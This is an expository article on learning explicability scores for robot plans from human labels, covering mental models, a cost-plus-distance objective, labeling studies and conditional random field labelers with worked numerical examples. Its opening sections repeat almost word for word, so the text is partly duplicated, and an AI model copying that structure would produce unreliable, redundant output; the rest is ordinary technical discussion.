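# Learning explicability scores from human judgments of robot plans

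## What is an explicability score, and why learn it from people?

An explicability score is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a robot's plan matches what a person watching the robot expects it to do. Researchers at Arizona State University proposed the idea in 2015 for robots that receive a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. Such a robot can choose a plan that is correct and efficient but confuses people nearby. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that someone asks to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or drive to the window and block the sun. Blocking the sun may well use the least battery power, because the robot only has to drive there and stop, but people would expect it to use the blinds or the lights.

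The usual argument for explicability is that people who cannot make sense of a robot have to think harder around it and may get hurt. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha, et al., 2016) adds lost trust and lower productivity to the list, though the study measured only how people judged plans.

### The robot model and the mental model

A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the robot from a starting state to a goal. In the classical planning behind this work, a state is a set of facts, such as "the lights are on" or "the robot is at the window". Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out), effects (facts that the action adds to the state or removes from it) and a cost. A plan is valid if the goal holds after the last action. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the valid plan with the lowest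 cost is the cost-optimal plan.

The robot model is the robot's own description of its actions, with their preconditions, effects and costs. Engineers usually write it in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The person watching, called the observer, has a mental model, which is an unwritten set of beliefs about what the robot's actions, preconditions, effects and costs are. In the darkened room, the observer may not know that driving has a low cost for this robot and reaching for a blind cord has a high one, and may never have considered that the robot could block light with its body.

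Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves, which its sensors and steering make safe. A passenger who assumes the car drives about as well as he does thinks these moves are reckless.

Planning researchers had already built robots that model a person's abilities and intentions in order to help or at least stay out of the way. Zhang and colleagues describe the mental model as one level deeper, because the robot now needs a model of itself as the person sees it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this line of research, describes this model as a model of expectation, which may contain courses of action that the robot cannot execute. For example, a person may wrongly expect a wheeled robot to take the stairs.

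### An objective with a hidden term

Zhang and colleagues ask the planner for the plan that does best on two counts together:

minimize cost(plan) + α · dist(plan, expected plan)

The cost term, as in ordinary planning, is the sum of the action costs listed in the robot model. The distance term measures how much the robot's plan differs from the one the observer anticipates, and it is zero when the two coincide. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to bring its plan one unit closer to the observer's expectations. When α is zero, the planner chooses the cost-optimal plan. When α is very large, cost affects only the choice between plans that are equally close to what the observer expects.

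Suppose standing in the window uses 2 units of battery charge and is at distance 1 from the expected plan, while closing the blinds uses 5 units and is at distance 0. The totals are 2 + α and 5, so the robot closes the blinds when α is greater than 3. The formula doesn't determine α, so someone has to decide how much battery charge is worth using to avoid puzzling an observer.

The search considers only plans that are valid in the robot model. Even if the robot had the mental model, planning with it alone could produce plans that are impossible or far too inefficient for the robot to carry out. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the mental model to guide the search.

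In practice, the distance term is hard to calculate directly because the robot does not know the mental model. A planner needs the expected plan to compute the distance, and that plan depends on a person's beliefs. Those beliefs can differ arbitrarily from the robot model, even in vocabulary. The robot model specifies every object and location, but people may think of a rover's work in coarse steps such as "collecting" or "observing", without considering which object it is collecting. There may also be several expected plans, as with the blinds and the light switch, so Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest one.

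Even with a perfect copy of the mental model, someone would still have to say which differences between plans people mind. In the driving domain of Kulkarni and colleagues, a car that signals before edging into the next lane is explicable, but one that signals afterwards is not. Both plans contain the same actions, so a measure that compared only the sets of actions would put them at distance zero. I think this example is the best argument for learning the score from people, because knowing everything the robot can do would not fix the error.

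## What is an explicability score, and why learn it from people?

An explicability score is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a robot's plan matches what a person watching the robot expects it to do. Researchers at Arizona State University proposed the idea in 2015 for robots that receive a goal and plan how to reach it themselves. Such a robot can choose a plan that is correct and efficient but confuses the people around it. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or drive to the window and stand there blocking the sun. Standing at the window may well use the least battery power, because the robot only has to drive there and stop, but people would expect it to adjust the blinds or switch off the lights.

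The usual argument for explicability is that people who cannot make sense of a robot have to think harder around it and may get hurt. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, add lost trust and lower productivity, but they measured only how people judged plans.

### The robot model and the mental model

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to take the robot from a starting state to a goal. In the classical planning this work builds on, a state is a set of facts, such as "the lights are on" or "the robot is at the window". Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out), effects (facts it adds to the state or removes from it) and a cost. A plan is valid if the goal holds after the last action. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the valid plan with the lowest cost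 is the cost-optimal plan.

The robot model is the robot's own description of its actions, with their preconditions, effects and costs. In this work it is a file in PDDL, a general language for planning problems. The mental model is what the observer, who watches the robot and knows its goal, believes those actions, preconditions, effects and costs to be. Nobody has written this model down. In the darkened room, the observer may not know that driving has a low cost for this robot, that reaching for a blind cord has a high cost, or that the robot can block light with its body.

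Kulkarni and colleagues give a higher-stakes example, a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, exactly calculated moves. These moves may be optimal given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has roughly his own driving ability sees them as reckless.

Planning researchers had already built robots that model a person's abilities and intentions in order to help or at least stay out of the way. The mental model lies one level deeper, as Zhang and colleagues put it, because the robot now needs a model of how the person sees the robot. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe it as a model of expectation, which may include courses of action that the robot cannot execute, such as a wheeled robot taking the stairs.

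### An objective with a hidden term

Zhang and colleagues look for the plan that does best on two counts together:

minimize cost(plan) + α · dist(plan, expected plan)

The cost term is the sum of the plan's action costs, which the robot model specifies, as in ordinary planning. The distance term measures how much the robot's plan differs from the one the observer expects, and it is zero when the two are the same. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to bring its plan one unit closer to what the observer expects. When α is zero, the planner chooses the cost-optimal plan. As α becomes very large, the planner uses cost only to break ties between plans that are equally close to the observer's expectations.

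Suppose standing in the window has a cost of 2 and a distance of 1 from the expected plan, while closing the blinds has a cost of 5 and a distance of 0. The totals are 2 + α and 5, so the robot closes the blinds once α exceeds 3. The formula doesn't determine α, so someone has to decide how much battery charge the robot should use to avoid puzzling an observer.

The search covers only plans that are valid in the robot model. Even if the robot knew the mental model, it could not simply plan with it, because the resulting plans might be impossible or far too inefficient for the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the mental model only to guide the search.

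In practice the planner cannot calculate the distance term directly, because the expected plan depends on a person's mental model, which the robot does not know. The mental model can differ arbitrarily from the robot model, even in vocabulary. People may think of a rover's work as "collecting" or "observing" without considering which object it is collecting, whereas the robot model specifies every object and location. There may also be several expected plans, as with the blinds and the light switch, so Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest one.

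Even with a perfect copy of the mental model, somebody would still have to work out which differences between plans people mind. In the driving domain of Kulkarni and colleagues, a car that signals before edging into the next lane is explicable, but one that signals only afterwards is not. Both plans contain the same actions, so a measure that compared only the sets of actions would put them at distance zero. Complete knowledge of what the robot can do and what the observer believes would not correct this mistake, which is a good reason to get the measure from people.

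### Labels or a hand-built model

Zhang and colleagues score plans without an explicit mental model. Citing psychological studies, they assume that people understand behavior by attaching subgoals to it. For example, someone who sees a series of arm movements thinks "picking up the cup". An action is inexplicable if no subgoal comes to mind. They therefore replace the distance with F(L(plan)), where L gives the labels people would assign to the plan's actions and F is a fixed rule that turns those labels into a number, usually based on the share of actions that received a label. To learn L, they train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking its neighbors into account, on plans that people have already labeled. The trained model can then be used to score plans that no one has seen.

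A large share of labeled actions means a small distance, so the share has to be reversed before it enters the objective. Sreedharan and colleagues do this by counting the actions with empty labels, which gives an inexplicability score that a planner can add to its objective as another term to minimize.

This method went through several versions. *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots* (Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati, 2015), a preprint about robots that work alongside people, had the same objective and labeling, but used the word "explainability" and tested the method on synthetic data. In 2016, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues used the present name in a short workshop paper, *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, and ran a test in which people labeled videos of a real robot. The fuller paper with the darkened room appeared in 2017 at ICRA, a large robotics conference.

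Kulkarni and colleagues posted the other method as a preprint in 2016 and later revised it; the book dates the published version to 2019. In this method, a person writes the mental model by hand, in the same notation as the robot model. A planner can then compute the expected plans, which the method takes to be the optimal plans under the mental model. The method uses learning for the distance between a robot plan and the expected plans. People score a set of robot plans, and a regression maps several measures of how each plan differs from the nearest expected plan onto those scores.

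Labels require only annotators and a list of subgoals, but an empty label records only that an action made no sense, not what the person expected instead. A hand-built model supplies that expected plan, but only if the modeler has understood the observer correctly and the observer expects the optimal plan. Kulkarni and colleagues defend the first condition for homes and factories, where people largely agree on how to do a task. The second is less secure, since Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most work in the area assumes perfectly rational people, and that the nearest expected plan is only a stand-in for the one the person has in mind. Someone who closes the blinds every evening may expect a robot to close them out of habit, without having worked out an optimal plan.

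### Explicable, good, predictable, legible

A high explicability score is not evidence that a plan is good. The lane change may be optimal and still alarm the passenger, while a gentler, suboptimal one pleases him. If the observer expects optimal plans, the most explicable plan is also optimal for the robot only where the mental model and the robot model have the same optimal plan.

Legibility concerns an observer who does not know the robot's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups, its motion is legible if an onlooker can soon tell which cup it is reaching for, and predictable if it is the motion that someone who already knows which cup would expect. *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes these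 as inferences in opposite directions, from movement to goal for legibility and from goal to movement for predictability. The 2013 experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. For example, an arm that swings wide to make its target obvious leaves the direct path that an observer who knows the target would expect.

Motion predictability in this sense is closely related to explicability, and Kulkarni and colleagues treat the two as the same. They add that movement is the easier case because people share a simple model of it (go straight where possible), whereas many domains with virtual tasks, or a mix of physical and virtual ones, have no single widely accepted model. Movement also doesn't capture everything about a robot's behavior. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot can follow the same path carrying a cup or a knife, and Kulkarni and colleagues imagine one that heads straight for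 its goal while making an ear-piercing noise.

For whole tasks, "predictability" has come to mean how well an observer can name the next subgoal. In a version defined by Sreedharan and colleagues, a plan already under way is more predictable when there are fewer ways to complete it. They use grid examples to show how this differs from explicability. In one, a robot with a protruding arm avoids the direct route because the arm might hit a wall. The observer, who has not thought of the arm, finds the detour inexplicable, but once the robot is on it there may be only one way to continue, which makes the plan predictable. In another, several routes are equally short and all are explicable, but only one has a first step that rules out the rest, which makes it more predictable.

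Some papers tie explicability and predictability more closely together. In the 2015 preprint, Zhang and colleagues argue that people can hardly predict the next task if they don't understand the current one, and their measure gives no credit for a prediction made at an unlabeled action. The survey *Explicability?* (2018) likewise treats predictability as explicability plus the requirement that the plan be easy to distinguish from its alternatives. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because predictability measured by asking people for the next subgoal depends on their understanding, while predictability measured by counting completions does not.

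*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) compares the three notions, and the book extends the comparison with an observer who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For explicability, the observer weighs the hypothesis that the robot follows the mental model against the hypothesis that it follows something the observer cannot account for. A plan is explicable to the extent that it keeps the mental model believable. For legibility, the observer drops the second hypothesis and is unsure which of several specific models the robot follows, such as models with different goals.

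A robot can also keep its puzzling plan and explain it, which changes the user's mental model instead of the robot's behavior. Kulkarni and colleagues regard explanation as a complement to explicable planning, but one that takes the user's attention and sometimes isn't possible because the robot has no way to communicate. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes both strategies as ways to close the gap between the robot's model and the user's idea of it. That seems slightly inaccurate for explicable plans, which leave the gap as it is and only avoid behavior the user wouldn't expect.

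### What people expect and what they want

In the workshop paper, Zhang and colleagues reject inverse reinforcement learning, an existing way for robots to learn from people, as a method for learning explicability scores. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from a person's actions the rewards that would make those actions sensible. But what people expect of a robot may differ from what they would do themselves. Someone who darkens a room by drawing heavy curtains may expect a small wheeled robot to go for the light switch. What people expect can also differ from what they want. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may expect it to bump into the chairs and wish that it wouldn't.

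The early versions of this work did not clearly separate whether people expect a plan from whether they like it. The 2015 preprint counts a person's preferences as part of how that person interprets the robot. In its example, the easy but objectionable way to darken a room is to break the light bulbs, and the workshop paper keeps this example. But people object to broken bulbs even when they expect the robot to break them. In the 2017 version, the robot stands in the window instead, which is odd but does no damage, so the example isolates unexpectedness much better.

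The distinction between what people expect and what they want becomes unclear again when researchers collect data. Kulkarni and colleagues built the mental model for their driving domain by asking people what the car *should* do. All 20 respondents agreed, for example, that it should signal before a lane change. People could answer such a question based on what they expect, what they want or what they know of traffic law, and a model built from their answers includes all three.

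## What do people label, and how do labels become a score?

To learn an explicability score, researchers show people a robot's plan, usually one action at a time, and ask a question about each action. The question varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues asked which subgoal the action served. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), a revision of the preprint with the lane-changing car, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues asked whether the action was explicable. Two other studies from Arizona State University used more everyday words. In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues had people direct a simulated rescue robot and asked them after each action whether it made sense. In *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, Gong and Zhang showed people a simulated robot maid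 and let them choose between "questionable" and "continue".

| Study | Question | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which subgoal does this action serve? | A task label or none | 13 people from a university campus |
| Zhang and colleagues | How comprehensible was the whole plan? | 1 to 10 | The same 13 people |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Is this action explicable? | 1 or 0 | 20 licensed drivers, for the car's training plans |
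| Zakershahrak and colleagues | Does this action make sense? | Yes or no | People directing the robot, in 34 recorded runs |
| Gong and Zhang | Is this action questionable? | "Questionable" or "continue" | Online workers, 20 in each of two conditions |

The training labels did not always come from the people in the table. Zhang and colleagues labeled the training plans for their block-stacking robot themselves, and the 13 people from campus labeled only the test plans. Gong and Zhang generated their training labels with a fixed rule. The rule gave an action a task label if someone who didn't know where things were in the house would see the action as part of making coffee or cleaning the bathroom. Their model learned about subgoals, while the people who tested it looked for questionable actions.

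### Labeling a rover's plan

For the subgoal question, researchers write a list of subgoals for each domain in advance. In principle an annotator can attach several subgoals to one action, so a list of three allows eight labels, including the empty one. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most one subgoal per action, which leaves four labels, because they found this easier for participants. In their block-stacking test the only subgoal was "building tower", so participants only had to judge whether an action helped to build the tower.

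Their worked example has three subgoals: COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. A rover on a grid of nine numbered locations has to put a resource into an empty storage area and observe two marked locations. The annotator knows this goal and watches the plan unfold, without seeing any later actions. Each action gets two labels, one for the subgoal it serves now and one for the subgoal that the annotator expects next. Zhang and colleagues imagine that a person might label the start of a plan like this:

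| Step | Action | Subgoal now | Subgoal expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | START | COLLECT |
| 1 | Drive from 5 to 4 | COLLECT | STORE |
| 2 | Load the resource at 4 | COLLECT | STORE |
| 3 | Drive from 4 to 1 | OBSERVE | STORE |
| 4 | Drive from 1 back to 4 | empty | empty |

A resource is at location 4, near the storage area, so the annotator expects the rover to collect and store it. The first two actions fit that expectation. The third surprises the annotator, who can still explain it because the rover could be on its way to observe location 0. Then the rover drives back for no apparent reason, and the annotator leaves both labels empty.

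The explicability score is the share of actions with a non-empty label:

explicability score = actions with a task label / all actions

Three of the four actions have a label, so the score so far is 3/4. The starting marker doesn't count as an action. Kulkarni and colleagues use the same fraction, dividing the number of actions marked 1 by the total number of actions.

The two questions can still give the same plan different scores. Kulkarni and colleagues describe an action marked 1 as one that follows the person's expectation. The rover's third action did not, so by that description it gets a 0 and the score drops to 2/4. The action passes under the subgoal question because the annotator found a purpose for it after it happened. Finding a purpose afterward is a weaker requirement than expecting the action, and it fits poorly with an objective that penalizes distance from the expected plan.

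The second label measures task predictability. An action gets credit if it has exactly one current label and the annotator has correctly named the subgoal that follows when that label changes. It also gets credit if the annotator expects no further subgoal and names none for the rest of the plan. The predictability score is the share of steps that get credit, here including the starting marker. In the rover example, only the starting marker gets credit, because the annotator correctly expected COLLECT and then kept waiting for STORE. Predictability so far is 1/5, while the explicability score is 3/4.

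Zhang and colleagues also wrote a rule that labels simulated rover plans without human labelers. After each action, a planner computes a new plan from the rover's current position to the goal. If this plan is no shorter than the previous one, the action gets an empty label. Otherwise the rule assigns a subgoal based on which target is closest, and leaves the label empty if targets tie. An empty label is odd for a tie, because someone who watches a rover approach two useful targets at once may not know which it will visit first, but would hardly call the movement inexplicable.

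### Length and padding

Because the score is a fraction, it depends on the length of the plan. A plan of five actions, one of them inexplicable, scores 0.8. If the robot adds five actions that people accept, the score rises to 0.9, although the inexplicable action presumably puzzles an observer just as much as before. A planner that required a score of at least 0.9 would allow one inexplicable action in a plan of ten and five in a plan of fifty.

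In the rescue task of Zakershahrak and colleagues, a plan contains both the robot's actions and the commands of the person directing it. They count every human action as explicable, though they admit this is disputable. Suppose people accept seven of a robot's ten actions, which gives a score of 0.7. Adding five human commands to the plan raises the score to 12/15, or 0.8, even though the robot behaves no better. Their planner partly avoids this problem by multiplying the share of inexplicable actions by the plan's length, which gives the number of inexplicable actions. That number is one for both the five-action plan and the ten-action plan above. But they still report their results as shares.

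Zhang and colleagues recognized that their formula seems to reward padding a plan with redundant actions, especially when α is large and extra cost matters little. They consider this unlikely to work, because an action's label depends on its context and people would not keep accepting pointless actions. The rover's fourth action supports their view, since driving back and forth is about the simplest padding available to a rover and it gets an empty label.

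Their reply is less convincing for padding that looks purposeful. A rover could take a slightly roundabout route to the storage area, and an annotator might label every step STORE. The reply also concerns labels from people. A planner uses labels from a trained model, which can accept actions that people would reject. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues note that their type of conditional random field does not directly model connections between observations in different states, giving driving back and forth as an example. They later describe the model as sufficient for their test domains, but their tests were not designed to check whether it would accept padding from a planner.

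The score also depends on how finely an engineer divides a plan into actions. In the driving domain of Kulkarni and colleagues, a lane change consists of three "squeeze" actions. If annotators accept all three and reject a turn signal that comes afterwards, the score is 3/4. If the same lane change were divided into six smaller actions, the score would be 6/7, or about 0.86, even though the car moves the same way.

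### Partial plans and missing actions

A planner builds a plan one action at a time, and the score can rise or fall with each new action. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking spot, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Its score falls from 1 after two actions to 2/3 after the third. The rover's score could rise from 3/4 to 4/5 if its fifth action made sense. Dropping partial plans with low scores would save a lot of work, but it is risky because one of them may lead to the best complete plan. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore let their planner keep searching after it finds a first solution.

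The late signal in the lane change causes a different problem. The car's mistake was moving over before signaling, but annotators can only label actions that the car performed. One annotator might accept the three squeezes and reject the signal at the end, which gives 3/4. Another might reject the squeezes and accept the signal, which gives 1/4. Their scores differ by half the scale even though they agree about what the car did wrong. If the car never signals, an annotator can object only by rejecting squeezes that would have been fine after a signal.

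### Severity

Every inexplicable action in a plan lowers the score by the same amount. If two plans are the same length and each has one inexplicable action, a delivery robot that briefly drives the wrong way loses as much as one that puts a full cup on top of a laptop.

Zhang and colleagues present the plain share as one example of a rule for turning labels into a number, so researchers could replace it with another. In the preprint, they call the rule domain-specific, which leaves room for engineers to give dangerous actions more weight. In the 2017 version, they call it domain-independent. They use the plain share in both.

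*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) compares costs under the observer's mental model instead. A plan is explicable if the observer would consider its cost close to the best available plan's, so the excess cost can serve as a graded measure of inexplicability. Suppose an observer thinks the best way to deliver a cup and a laptop costs 6, the same delivery with a short detour costs 7, and carrying both on one tray costs 20 because the cup might spill. The detour then has an excess cost of 1, and the shared tray has an excess cost of 14. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this measure works only if researchers know the observer's cost function exactly and the observer judges plans by cost alone.

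### Expected, understood or approved?

The shared tray comes from an experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which a robot saves a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device together. The label this action gets could depend a lot on how the question is worded. If asked which subgoal the action serves, an annotator would probably answer "delivery", so the action counts as explicable. If asked whether it makes sense, the same person might say yes because it saves a trip, or no because it is careless. If "questionable" were an option, they would have good reason to choose it. We can't tell from any of these answers whether the person expected the robot to do it.

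In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, anyone who knows the bulb-breaking robot's goal can see why it breaks a bulb. An annotator answering the subgoal question could therefore give every action a task label, and the plan would score 1 even if people strongly objected to it.

In the delivery experiment, the mental model reflected approval as well as expectation. The expert who wrote it gave riskier actions, such as putting items on the same tray, a higher cost because they might damage the items, so the model was built to expect the careful plan. Participants gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they were surprised or thought it was a bad idea.

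Participants in the robot-maid study had a further reason to look for mistakes. Gong and Zhang inserted an average of 1.75 random actions into each plan, and participants knew the researchers were checking how well they could spot them. Participants marked 3.03 actions per plan as questionable when the robot stayed silent, and 2.48 when it announced its intentions. At least some of these answers were probably guesses about which actions were random. Gong and Zhang describe the lower number as a reduction in criticism of the robot. One participant commented that without knowing the reason for an action, "I might think that it was wrong to do that action".

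None of these researchers asked the same people two of the questions about single actions, so their work doesn't measure the effect of wording. Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing methods in the block-stacking test, where they collected both action labels and ratings from 1 to 10. The two agreed fairly well, but people rated each plan right after marking its odd actions, which may have shaped the rating. Having a separate group rate only whole plans would have been a stronger check, and would also have shown whether one alarming action lowers a rating more than several strange ones.

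The two kinds of judgment also differ in timing. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish observers who watch a plan as it happens from observers who analyze it as a whole, and they define explicability for the second case. For a plan still in progress, they suggest comparing what the robot has done so far with the ways the observer expects it to continue. The rover's annotator sees the plan in progress and has to label the drive back to location 4 without knowing what comes next. If a later action reveals the reason for the drive, a rating of the whole plan can take that reason into account, but the label stays empty unless the researchers let the annotator change it.

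## How does a sequence labeler learn people's labels?

A planner compares far more plans than people could label, so it needs a program to predict the labels people would give. Zhang and colleagues used a conditional random field (CRF), a type of model common in text processing. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, explain why it helps to label a sequence as a whole. "New York" is a location, but "New York Times" is an organization, so the right label for one word depends on the labels around it. Similarly, a robot's drive to location 4 may be part of collecting a resource or storing one, and the surrounding actions often show which.

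### Features of an action

Before the CRF can label a plan, a program turns each action into a list of features. Zhang and colleagues used the action's description and the facts that are true after it, which they call plan features. For the rover's first action, driving from 5 to 4, the features include "navigate", "rover at 4", "resource 0 at 2", "resource 1 at 4" and "storage at 3".

These facts come from the robot model, and Zhang and colleagues note in the preprint that people don't have to understand them. People may not even be able to observe them. In the block-stacking test, heavy and light blocks looked the same to participants, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers. If the robot model lists each block's weight as a fact, the labeler can use it to predict the labels of people who don't know which block is heavy. This may help, because a heavy block is often the reason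 a plan looks strange. It may also cause wrong predictions in a new task where the robot has no reason to avoid the heavy block.

### Scoring a sequence of labels

A linear-chain CRF has a weight for each combination of a feature and a label. Adding the weights of an action's features for one label gives a fit score, which measures how well that label suits the action without considering neighboring labels. The model also has a weight for each pair of neighboring labels, such as COLLECT followed by STORE. The total for a sequence of labels is the sum of its fit scores and neighbor weights.

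Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot stacks a block, moves another aside and then stacks a third. Each action can be labeled "building" or "none", the empty label. The two stacking actions each have a fit score of 2 for "building" and 0 for "none". The middle action scores 0 for "building" and 1.5 for "none". Each pair of neighboring actions with the same label adds 1.

Taken alone, the middle action should get the label "none". But if all three actions are labeled "building", the fit scores add up to 4 and the two equal pairs add 2, for a total of 6. The sequence "building, none, building" has no equal pairs, so its total is just the sum of its fit scores, 5.5. Labeling all three "building" scores higher because the context outweighs the evidence from the middle action itself.

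To turn these totals into probabilities, the CRF raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each total, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all possible sequences. In this example the sum is about 902. The sequence with three "building" labels has a total of 6, and e⁶ is about 403, so its probability is about 403/902, or 0.447.

| Labels | Total | Probability | Explicability score |
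|---|---|---|---|
| building, building, building | 6 | 0.447 | 1 |
| building, none, building | 5.5 | 0.271 | 2/3 |
| building, none, none | 4.5 | 0.100 | 1/3 |
| none, none, building | 4.5 | 0.100 | 1/3 |
| none, none, none | 3.5 | 0.037 | 0 |
| building, building, none | 3 | 0.022 | 2/3 |
| none, building, building | 3 | 0.022 | 2/3 |
| none, building, none | 0 | 0.001 | 1/3 |

The general formula, which Sutton and McCallum give as the definition of a linear-chain CRF, is:

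p(labels | plan) = exp( Σₜ Σₖ θₖ · fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) ) / Z(plan)

Here yₜ is the label of action t, yₜ₋₁ is the previous label, and xₜ stands for the features available at action t. Each fₖ is a function that usually equals 1 when a particular combination of labels and features occurs and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is its weight. Z(plan) is the sum from the example, taken over every possible label sequence for this plan, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

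### The equation in the paper

Zhang and colleagues print a different equation:

p(x, y) = (1/Z) · Π Φ(x_A, y_A)

In this equation, x is the sequence of observations made during the plan, y is the sequence of labels, and each Φ scores a small group of these variables. The equation defines a joint distribution, which gives a probability to the plan as well as to its labels, so Z in the preprint is a sum over both x and y. Sutton and McCallum use this form for a wider family of models and reserve the name "conditional random field" for models of the labels given the input.

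A joint model of this kind would be much harder to calculate because its Z would sum over every possible sequence of observations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even their 4 × 4 rover domain has on the order of 10²⁰ states. In the conditional model, the plan is fixed, so Z sums only over the plan's possible labels.

The printed equation is probably a slip in notation, since Zhang and colleagues call their model a linear-chain CRF throughout. With the same weights, the joint and conditional forms would choose the same labels for a given plan, because dividing by the probability of the plan doesn't change which labels are most probable. They differ in training, where a joint model also has to learn which plans the robot tends to produce. Sutton and McCallum warn that this can make its labels less accurate.

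Zhang and colleagues chose the CRF over a hidden Markov model because the CRF relaxes assumptions about how observations depend on labels. A hidden Markov model describes inputs and labels jointly, and it assumes that each observation depends only on the current label. Relaxing that assumption is a good reason to choose the CRF when features overlap as much as "rover at 4" and "resource 1 at 4" do. But Sutton and McCallum note that joint models can do better on small data sets, and the block-stacking labeler learned from 23 plans. Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing the CRF with a hidden Markov model or with a labeler that ignores neighboring labels, so we don't know how much the CRF improved the labels.

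### Finding the best sequence

The usual way to label a new plan is to choose the most probable sequence of labels. Listing every possible sequence is practical for three actions and two labels, which give eight sequences, but not for 20 actions and four labels, which give more than a trillion.

The Viterbi algorithm avoids the list by going through the plan once and keeping, for each label, only the best total so far that ends in that label. In the example, these totals are 2 for "building" and 0 for "none" after the first action, and 3 and 3.5 after the second. For the third action, "building" can follow "building" (3 + 1 + 2 = 6) or "none" (3.5 + 0 + 2 = 5.5), so the algorithm keeps 6. The best sequence ending in "none" totals only 4.5. For 20 actions and four labels, the algorithm adds a neighbor weight about 300 times.

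After two actions, the leading label sequence was "building, none", but the third action changed the second action's label. The CRF can therefore relabel an action based on later ones, even when the people who labeled its training data, like the rover's annotator, had no chance to do so.

### What the best sequence leaves out

If a planner scores a plan using only its most probable label sequence, the tower plan in the example gets 1.0, the same score it would get if that sequence were certain. But the sequence has a probability of only 0.447, so under the model a person would more likely than not leave at least one label empty.

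The forward-backward algorithm calculates the probability of each label for each action. It works much like Viterbi but adds up the probabilities of alternative label sequences instead of keeping only the highest. The probability of "building" is 0.84 for the first action, 0.49 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The average, about 0.72, is the expected explicability score. The middle action is slightly more likely to be "none" than "building", even though the most likely sequence labels it "building".

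This difference matters to a planner because another plan with three nearly certain labels would also score 1.0 by its best sequence, and the planner would then choose between the two plans by cost alone. The average would give the two plans different scores, and it also suits the objective better. With α at 10, scoring by the best sequence adds no penalty to the tower plan's cost, while scoring by the average adds about 2.8.

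The score from the best sequence can also change abruptly. Suppose the middle action's fit score for "none" rises from 1.9 to 2.1. The best sequence switches to "building, none, building" and the score drops from 1.0 to 0.67, while the average falls only from 0.68 to 0.65. A small change in the training data could therefore change which plan the robot chooses.

Task predictability is harder to average. Whether an action gets credit depends on its own label and on the first later action with a different label, so the probabilities for single actions are not enough. Sutton and McCallum describe how to draw random label sequences from the model in proportion to their probability. A program could calculate the predictability of each sequence and average the results.

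### Learning the weights

Training starts from plans with known labels. The program searches for the weights that make those labels most probable, given the plans. It usually subtracts a penalty for large weights to keep features that appear in only a few examples from dominating.

For each weight, the program compares how often the weight's combination of features and labels occurs in the training data with how often the model predicts it. Suppose an annotator labels the tower plan "building, none, building". This sequence has no equal neighbors, but the model with the example's weights predicts 1.21 equal pairs on average, so training lowers the bonus for equal neighbors. Training also raises the weights that connect the middle action's features with "none", because the annotator chose that label and the model gave it a probability of only 0.51.

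The program repeats these adjustments over all training plans until the observed and expected counts match, apart from the effect of the penalty. With the standard penalty on the squares of the weights, a linear-chain CRF has exactly one best set of weights. Two research groups using the same labels, features and penalty should therefore get the same labeler, which is an advantage over neural networks.

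The CRF's computation grows with the square of the number of labels, because it covers every possible pair of neighboring labels. The rover's four labels give 16 pairs. To learn predictability as well, Zhang and colleagues combine the current subgoal and the expected next one into a single label, which gives 16 possible labels and 256 pairs. If annotators could attach several subgoals to an action, there would be 64 combined labels and 4,096 pairs, few of which would appear in a small set of labeled plans. The block-stacking labeler avoided this problem because it had only one subgoal and didn't predict the next one.

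### Renaming the objects

Zhang and colleagues turned the 23 labeled block-stacking plans into about 15,000 training samples by copying each plan many times with different object names. The features include these names, so if block A happened to be at the bottom of the tower in most of the 23 plans, the labeler could learn to associate A with that position. An annotator who sees identical-looking blocks wouldn't care which one the robot model calls A. Across the renamed copies, each name appears in many roles, so a particular name no longer predicts a label.

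Zakershahrak and colleagues did the same for their rescue robot, creating another 1,000 versions with different symbols for each of their 16 training problems.

The copies contain no new human judgments. Each of the 23 plans appears about 650 times, always with the same labels, so any wrong label is repeated just as often. The copies also give no information about how people would label kinds of plans missing from the original 23. The most explicable plan differed from the cost-optimal one in only four of the 23 problems, so the labeler may have had few examples of the behavior it most needed to recognize.

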